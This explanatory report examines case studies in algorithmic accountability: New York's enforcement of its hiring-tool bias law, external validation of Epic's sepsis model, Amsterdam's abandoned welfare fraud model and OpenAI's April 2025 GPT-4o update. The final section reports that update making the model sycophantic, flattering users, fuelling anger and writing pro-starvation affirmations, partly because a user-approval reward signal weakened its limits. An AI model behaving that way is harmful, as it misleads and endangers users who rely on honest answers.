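The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective".

The city relied mainly on complaints, so the auditors tested whether a complaint could get through. They phoned 311, the city's general helpline, with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

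The auditors also rechecked the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors found at least 17 potential problems, including with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them and the way companies had posted the results. Nobody has established how many of these were actual violations. The department had chosen the 32 companies from lists, by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. All of them had therefore made at least some effort to comply, and the review couldn't reveal anything about companies that had posted nothing.

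The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But complaints would be scarce even if many employers were breaking the law, because few applicants can tell whether software rejected them and most of the test complaints were misrouted.

The point about resources is fairer. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), given to the City Council that June, the department's head at the time said the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the previous administration had given it no new resources for the law.

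The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to fix how it handles complaints, track when annual audits are due and ask the city's technology office for help. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals matter more than the promises because the city still depends on complaints from people who mostly can't know they have grounds to complain.

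### Changes in 2026

The department has a new head, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City*, a November 2026 warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the mayor has given the department more money and staff, and that it has a new research and analytics division. Levine's plan for AI emphasizes enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale lists algorithmic decisions among his priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it isn't clear how much of the new capacity will go to Local Law 144.

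The city's rule takes its sex and race categories from a report that large employers file with the federal EEOC. In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2-1 to end that report (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*), so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

The EEOC also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines behind the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review reported that the agency expected to finish in November 2026, with the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Auditors in New York could keep calculating the same ratios, but the 0.80 threshold would lose much of its official backing. That could increase or decrease disclosure. Employers might be more willing to publish a low ratio if they no longer feared a federal investigation, or they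 might stop caring whether it was low.

### What a narrow number is good for

Before Local Law 144, employers in New York had no legal duty to publish anything about how their hiring software treated different groups. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits of automated tools. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, so the gain in public information has been small.

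The other advantage is that anyone can check the arithmetic, which isn't true of a letter grade that depends on how much effort an assessor thinks an attack would take. The city's own worked example shows why this is useful, because it contains a mistake. In the table by race and ethnicity, the tool selects 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, for a ratio of 0.97. In the table that splits the same applicants by sex as well, the Hispanic men and women add up to 172 selected out of 395, which gives about 0.84. The figures for every other racial group match. A reader can find the mistake with simple addition, but only because the city requires the counts as well as the ratios. (Nobody outside the company can check the counts themselves.)

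The law may also have changed what some employers do. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had moved away from the tools even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. In *Null Compliance*, one employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this helped applicants, because employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software they replaced.

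The city could learn much more from the same ratio if it changed who has to report. There is now no central register of audits, and an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to it can report nothing. If every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement of why it didn't need one, a missing document would be a violation that anyone could spot.

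## The Epic sepsis model: accuracy on paper and in the ward

New York's bias audits don't measure whether a hiring tool finds good workers. The Epic sepsis model, a warning system used in hundreds of US hospitals, did come with accuracy figures from its developer. Independent researchers tested the model and found it much less accurate than those figures indicated.

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the body's organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* puts the number of adult hospital stays for sepsis in the US at about 1.7 million a year and cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. The usual treatment is antibiotics and fluids, so the hard part is noticing sepsis in time.

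Older sepsis alarms were not much help. T. Scott Isbell of Saint Louis University Hospital told a conference that one alarm there, which relied on general signs of inflammation, "fired all the time" (Aquino, 2019). The Epic model was supposed to be more selective. Every 15 or 20 minutes, it uses a patient's vital signs, lab results and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Staff get a warning when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

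### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' electronic records software, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The software included the sepsis model, so a hospital could adopt it without finding a new supplier.

The early evidence for the model came from Epic, which built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic didn't name the three organisations the data came from, and the model was proprietary, which made it hard for outsiders to examine.

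Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, meaning a test on patients whose data the developer hadn't used, in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They reviewed the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. A stay counted as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code and signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. The alert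 threshold was a score of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, was 843 / 2,552, or 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

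Accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure. The model classified about 80% of hospital stays correctly, but an alarm that never went off would have been correct for about 93%.

Many of the 843 correct alerts would also have added little, because in 660 of those cases the patient got antibiotics in time. The other 183 patients did not. That is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

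The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's range. Singh attributed the gap to how each side had defined sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh didn't think Epic's analysis was wrong under its own definition. But hospitals want a warning about patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed yet, and NIST's "valid and reliable" requires evidence that the model works for that intended use.

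### What happens when a hospital moves the threshold

A hospital can lower the threshold to miss fewer cases, but it will get more false alarms. The middle row of this table shows the counts measured in Michigan. The other two rows are rough estimates fitted to those counts. They assume that risk follows a bell curve of the same width in patients with and without sepsis.

| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Patients flagged per day |
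|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher (estimate) | 380 | 2,170 | 2,200 | 15% | 15% | 8 |
| 6 (measured) | 843 | 1,709 | 6,128 | 33% | 12% | 22 |
| Lower (estimate) | 1,530 | 1,020 | 14,300 | 60% | 10% | 50 |

Lowering the threshold catches about 690 more cases but adds about 8,200 false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. Raising it reduces the number of alerts but hardly makes each one more likely to be correct, because the model poorly distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it.

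Whether 12 false alarms per extra case is acceptable depends on the hospital. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to check each flagged patient, the three settings require about 2, 5.5 and 12.5 hours of nursing time a day. A hospital with a dedicated sepsis team might readily accept the 12.5 hours. On a short-staffed ward, nurses would have to take that time from other patients or start ignoring alerts. If they ignored half of them at random, they would catch only 30% of cases at the lower threshold, fewer than if they responded to every alert at a threshold of 6. Choosing the right setting therefore requires knowing who responds to the alerts and what they do, as well as the model's statistics.

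Alerts can also wear staff down. MedCity News (2021) quoted an interviewee who thought the warnings caused nurses "moral distress" because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

Epic responded that the Michigan study had used a low threshold, which would produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. This reply is weak because Epic itself suggested a threshold between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*), and the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Survival matters more than any AUC, but other improvements in care at the same time could explain the link.

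### Whether the model was following the doctors

The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treating the patient. The doctor would then learn nothing new from the alert.

Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps detect sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers treated the earliest of these orders as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis. They measured the model's performance three times, leaving out more of the late scores each time.

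| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An evaluator who included every score could have reported a higher AUC than Epic did, but the model did no better than chance when only scores from before clinicians acted were included.

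Part of that drop occurs simply because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but the Epic model's fell further. The evaluation is also strict, because a doctor who orders a lactate test may only half suspect sepsis, and an alert an hour later could still sway the decision.

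According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic said that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its benefits for patients. The model could benefit patients even if Kamran and colleagues are right, because a reminder that contains no new information can still get a busy team to act sooner. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no faster when the hospital used the model.

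### The redesigned model at four health systems

Performance also varied a lot between hospitals. Across nine hospitals in one network, the original model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. In two county emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. About half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

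Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. Version 2, released in 2022, uses the international Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients' records.

The best evidence on version 2 comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They collected data on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting right after each switched to the new model. To compare the sites, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

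| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

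Version 2 is clearly better. At the same four sites, the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests, so its accuracy does not come mainly from picking up clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to what outsiders found.

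But one threshold wouldn't suit all four sites. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, but more than 60% at the other three sites, where it would also produce more alerts than the table implies.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee a larger share of correct alerts either. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of alerts are correct there than at Oregon because sepsis is much rarer among its patients.

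The bottom row of the table also matters. The model can't make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If those cases count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%. Counting them all as missed is a little harsh, since many of these patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, but a hospital can't expect the model to catch 60% of all its sepsis cases.

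The study may also overstate the model's accuracy, because staff were already receiving the new alerts, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics can help a patient qualify as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch. All four sites had tuned the model first, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips that step. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

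By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues report. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### What hospitals have a right to know

Since January 2025, US rules have required developers of federally certified records software to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool in the software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the list covers who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, the data behind it, and how the developer validated it. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes.

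In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology, which runs the certification programme, finalised a rule that removes that requirement. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Nonalgorithmic reports that the office gave three reasons, namely that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards", that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for nondiscrimination rules. Most public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, so hospitals that want the information about them will generally have to require it by contract.

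A model card might not have protected hospitals from the original sepsis model. Epic's information sheet already gave an AUC, and it was the flattering one. A careful buyer might also have spotted the problem from Epic's definition of sepsis, but the surest way to find it was to run the model on the hospital's own patients. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital do this, and note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

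## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare fraud model

From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to pick out childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. According to *AI Debris* (2026), the algorithm treated dual nationality as a risk factor, and a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) puts the number at nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

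Amsterdam started designing its own fraud model, Smart Check, in 2019, and its officials badly wanted to avoid another scandal. Unlike many of the hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis model, Amsterdam spent years testing Smart Check before it affected anyone. The model still did poorly in live use, and the city dropped it.

Much of the public evidence comes from a joint investigation by the journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center republished the main story, and Lighthouse Reports published its methodology separately. The city gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. Privacy law stopped it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back the totals, which they had to trust. They saw no sign of tampering, although the city couldn't fully reproduce some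 of its own earlier results.

### What Smart Check did

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city.

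The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening. Smart Check gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56 for investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model flagged applications, but employees decided on benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, describes three steps that followed a flag. One employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision.

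The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that roughly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes.

A model can treat nationalities differently even if nationality is left out of its data. If migrants have lived at more addresses on average, for example, a model that uses the number of past addresses can give them higher scores.

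The training data had problems too. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up any prejudice in them, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### The first model and the attempt to correct it

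The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results by citizenship.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
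| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

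The second row shows a gap of only 4 percentage points because it divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. The 18-point gap in the third row would matter more to someone whose application didn't need investigating. In the last row, the disparity is reversed, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. An auditor using New York's impact ratio would have looked only at the first row.

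The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers showed roughly the opposite pattern, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Overall, the first model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data so that some past cases counted for more and others for less. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them labelled that way. If each investigation-worthy Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each investigation-worthy non-Western case as 0.83, both groups have 50. Counting each remaining Western case as 0.83 and each remaining non-Western case as 1.25 brings those to 50 per group as well. Inputs that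 correlate with nationality are then less useful to the model for predicting the label.

On the old data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely to be wrongly flagged as before, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew. The city didn't notice the effect on parents because its bias analysis hadn't looked at whether applicants had children.

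### Who approved it and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city carried out privacy and human rights assessments, trained staff not to defer to the model, and listed Smart Check in the public register. On paper, the city had taken some steps to address most of the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

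Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, agreed that it had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" but thought it should stop anyway. He warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average but unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

The Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, also objected. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and drop age, but wanted the whole experiment to end.

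### What happened with real applicants

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' had been.

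The city's research website, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. According to its summary of the final evaluation, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The journalists' account of Smart Check's usefulness is more convincing than the city's, because they published the underlying counts and the city's summary gives no figures. Neither account rests on an ideal comparison, because Smart Check had taken over the first screening and caseworkers made no separate decisions on the same applications.

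The disagreement about bias is smaller than it looks, because the pilot could have produced a worrying result and still been too small to establish whether the model was biased. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a rate 22% higher for women. The gap would be 2.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.1 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

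### Why the bias changed direction

Nobody has fully explained the change. Lighthouse Reports found it hard to attribute the drop in performance to one cause, but the excess flags probably came from the threshold. A threshold that suits training data in which more than half of the cases deserve investigation will flag too many people when few applicants do. The city could have fixed that by raising the threshold.

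The bias is harder to account for. Reweighting corrects for a pattern in one set of old cases, and it can overshoot if the pattern changes. Suppose the uncorrected model wrongly flags 18% of non-Dutch applicants and 14% of Dutch ones, and the correction lowers the first figure by 4 points. If new applicants arrive for whom the uncorrected figures would have been 15% and 14%, the same correction produces 11% and 14%. The model is now harder on Dutch applicants, although nobody has touched it. (Real reweighting is messier than subtraction, but it can fail in the same way.)

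Overshooting can't fully explain the reversals, because the bias between men and women also reversed and the city had never tried to correct for sex. Reweighting might have affected that bias indirectly, the new applicants might have differed from the old ones, or the reversal might be noise.

### Why a model can't satisfy every fairness measure

Even with perfectly stable data, the city couldn't in general have equalised every row of its table. For example, in two groups of 1,000 applicants, 200 applications in group A and 500 in group B might need investigating. If the model catches 60% of these in each group, and a quarter of its flags are wrong in each, it correctly flags 120 people in A and wrongly flags 40. In B, it correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 100.

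The last two columns show what happens to group B if the city removes some of the wrongful flags in that group but still catches the same 300 cases.

| | Group A | Group B | B with 40 wrongful flags | B with 25 wrongful flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 16% | 40% | 34% | 32.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 4% | 10% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 5% | 20% | 8% | 5% |
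| Share of flags that were wrong | 25% | 25% | 12% | 8% |

Each version of B matches A on exactly one row. The version with 40 wrongful flags meets the standard Amsterdam chose, but people in B who needed no investigation are still more likely to be flagged than those in A.

The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that needs investigating, *w* the share of flags that are wrong, and *c* the share of cases needing investigation that the model catches. The chance that someone who needs no investigation gets flagged is then

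p / (1 − p) × w / (1 − w) × c

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.333 × 0.6, or 5%, and for group B it is 1 × 0.333 × 0.6, or 20%. If two groups have the same *w* and *c* but different *p*, the results must differ, unless the model flags nobody wrongly or catches nobody.

Lighthouse Reports goes too far in claiming that reducing bias on one measure will always increase it on another. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, and a model with no wrongful flags would have zeros in three of the four rows. The formula shows only that an imperfect model cannot close every gap when the groups' underlying rates differ.

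In Amsterdam, the underlying rates were uncertain because they depended on the judgement of city staff. The first model's results imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones needed investigating. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, part of that difference is bias and the table counts some wrongful flags as correct, neither of which the four measures would reveal.

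It is also legally unclear which measure to use. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### An objection that no bias score could answer

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, including welfare recipients and advocates. City staff presented Smart Check to it in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered processing everyone's personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, about 48 of the 1,600 people scored in the pilot would have applied fraudulently. The council also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data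 without transparency or democratic control.

This objection would have applied even if Smart Check had scored perfectly on fairness. If it had wrongly flagged exactly 5% of every group, the city would still have been calculating a suspicion score for everyone who asked for help. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had "distrusted it from the start".

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed. He thought there was "too much emotion" in the group and that its members feared another scandal. He may have been right about their mood, but proportionality is a serious legal argument. In February 2020 a court in The Hague had stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court did so because the law behind SyRI didn't strike a fair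 balance between catching fraud and protecting privacy.

One weakness of the objection is that caseworkers already read every application looking for irregularities, so applicants would be under suspicion with or without Smart Check. Taxpayers also have an interest in catching errors, and it would therefore be odd to let an advisory committee veto how the city looks for them.

Still, a lack of consent can affect how trustworthy a system is, as well as whether people trust it. The city addressed the council's objections where it could do so by deleting variables, but it never persuaded the council that the project was proportionate. The council stopped taking part after six months, and the city carried on. Elected city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking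 for a vote.

Contesting a flag would also have been difficult. The register describes several checks by staff but no way for an applicant to challenge the flag itself. People can challenge a decision about their benefits in court, as Albine Grumböck successfully did in the 1980s after a neighbour who worked for the welfare office spied on her and the office cut off her payments. But a wrongful Smart Check flag harms applicants before that decision, through scrutiny of their bank records, a home visit and a delayed payment.

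### Biased caseworkers

People who worked on Smart Check replied that the alternative was biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called ending it "a decision to go back to the analog process", which the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The same groups fared worse in the pilot, so stopping it may not have helped them. Jiahao Chen, an outside consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

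Caseworkers are also harder to examine than Smart Check. The city could run two versions of the model on the same old applications and count how many flags changed, but a caseworker who has seen an applicant's surname can't forget it and judge the file again.

A more recent case shows how hard human bias is to establish. In October 2026, Dutch media reported that people with bicultural surnames were fined more often and more heavily in fraud investigations by the UWV, the national benefits agency. According to Dagblad010's *Vijlbrief* (2026), the agency apologised for discriminatory remarks by some staff but said the data and method behind the analysis were too weak to support conclusions.

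This is a good reply to anyone who objects to Smart Check only because it was biased, but not to the council, whose members never defended the caseworkers. When asked about discrimination in the existing system, van der Vliet replied that they had always said it was there.

### Whether stopping the pilot was a success

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Arguably, the process worked: the city tried the model on a limited number of people, found that it did not achieve what was intended, and stopped before using it routinely. The city also let journalists study the failure. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

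But the model had passed its bias test and won the reviewers' approval before launch, and its problems emerged only in live use. By then, some applicants had faced real investigations because the model flagged them, and the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 paid to Deloitte. The main group that told the city to stop had done so 20 months earlier. So the monitoring worked, but the decision to launch looks poor.

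According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city stopped because it couldn't be certain of meeting its condition of preventing unintended discrimination. This reason was also odd, since no pilot could provide that certainty and caseworkers couldn't guarantee it either. De Koning wanted about 12 more months, which might have added roughly 4,800 applications at the pilot's pace. In the earlier illustration, a sample of that size would cut the margin of error from 3.1 points to 1.8, enough to tell whether a gap of 2.2 points was more than chance. But continuing would also have meant experimenting with a model that hadn't proved useful on thousands more people who needed money to live on. The model's failure to reduce investigations was a better reason to stop than the uncertain evidence of bias.

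### What the city has done since

The elected council backed the decision in April 2024. Bodaar later said of using AI to evaluate welfare applicants: "Niente, zero, nada. We're not going to do that anymore." The city also discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

Amsterdam hasn't given up algorithms in general. A month before the pilot ended, the city government wrote in a letter that doing without them was neither possible nor desirable (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Since July 2025 it has used a tool that picks out qualifying requests for municipal tax relief, with staff making the final decision (Algorithm Register, *Discharge advice tool*). That is a little closer to de Zwart's suggestion of an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

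Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials, reports that Amnesty wants a ban on governments using algorithms for risk profiling. The article also reports that there is strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work.

Amsterdam has been slow to address bias among its caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, concedes that the city can't prevent bias entirely because every person has it. The draft proposes piloting random checks in addition to those staff make when something looks suspicious.

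Random checks are a good idea, because caseworkers' suspicions don't affect who gets picked. If errors were equally common among randomly chosen Dutch and non-Dutch recipients, but staff investigated one group twice as often, the city would have much better evidence of bias than it has now. The results could also have given Smart Check more representative training data. But the letter is a draft, so it doesn't show that the checks took place.

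## The GPT-4o update that passed its launch tests

Amsterdam tested its fraud model for bias and was still surprised by the results when real people applied. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI's mistake was simpler than Amsterdam's, because its launch tests didn't check for sycophancy.

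### What happened in April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made it clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

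OpenAI wrote that, besides complimenting people excessively, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, and it wrote them.

### What each launch test found

OpenAI puts a new version through four kinds of check before everyone gets it.

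| Check | What it covers | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some disliked the change in tone, and some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
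| Small live trial | A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse of the model, whereas a flattering reply harms someone who asked an honest question. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to stop launches.

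None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers at the company were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process.

### How approval can rise while the advice gets worse

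OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt. OpenAI scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more responses like the high-scoring ones. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

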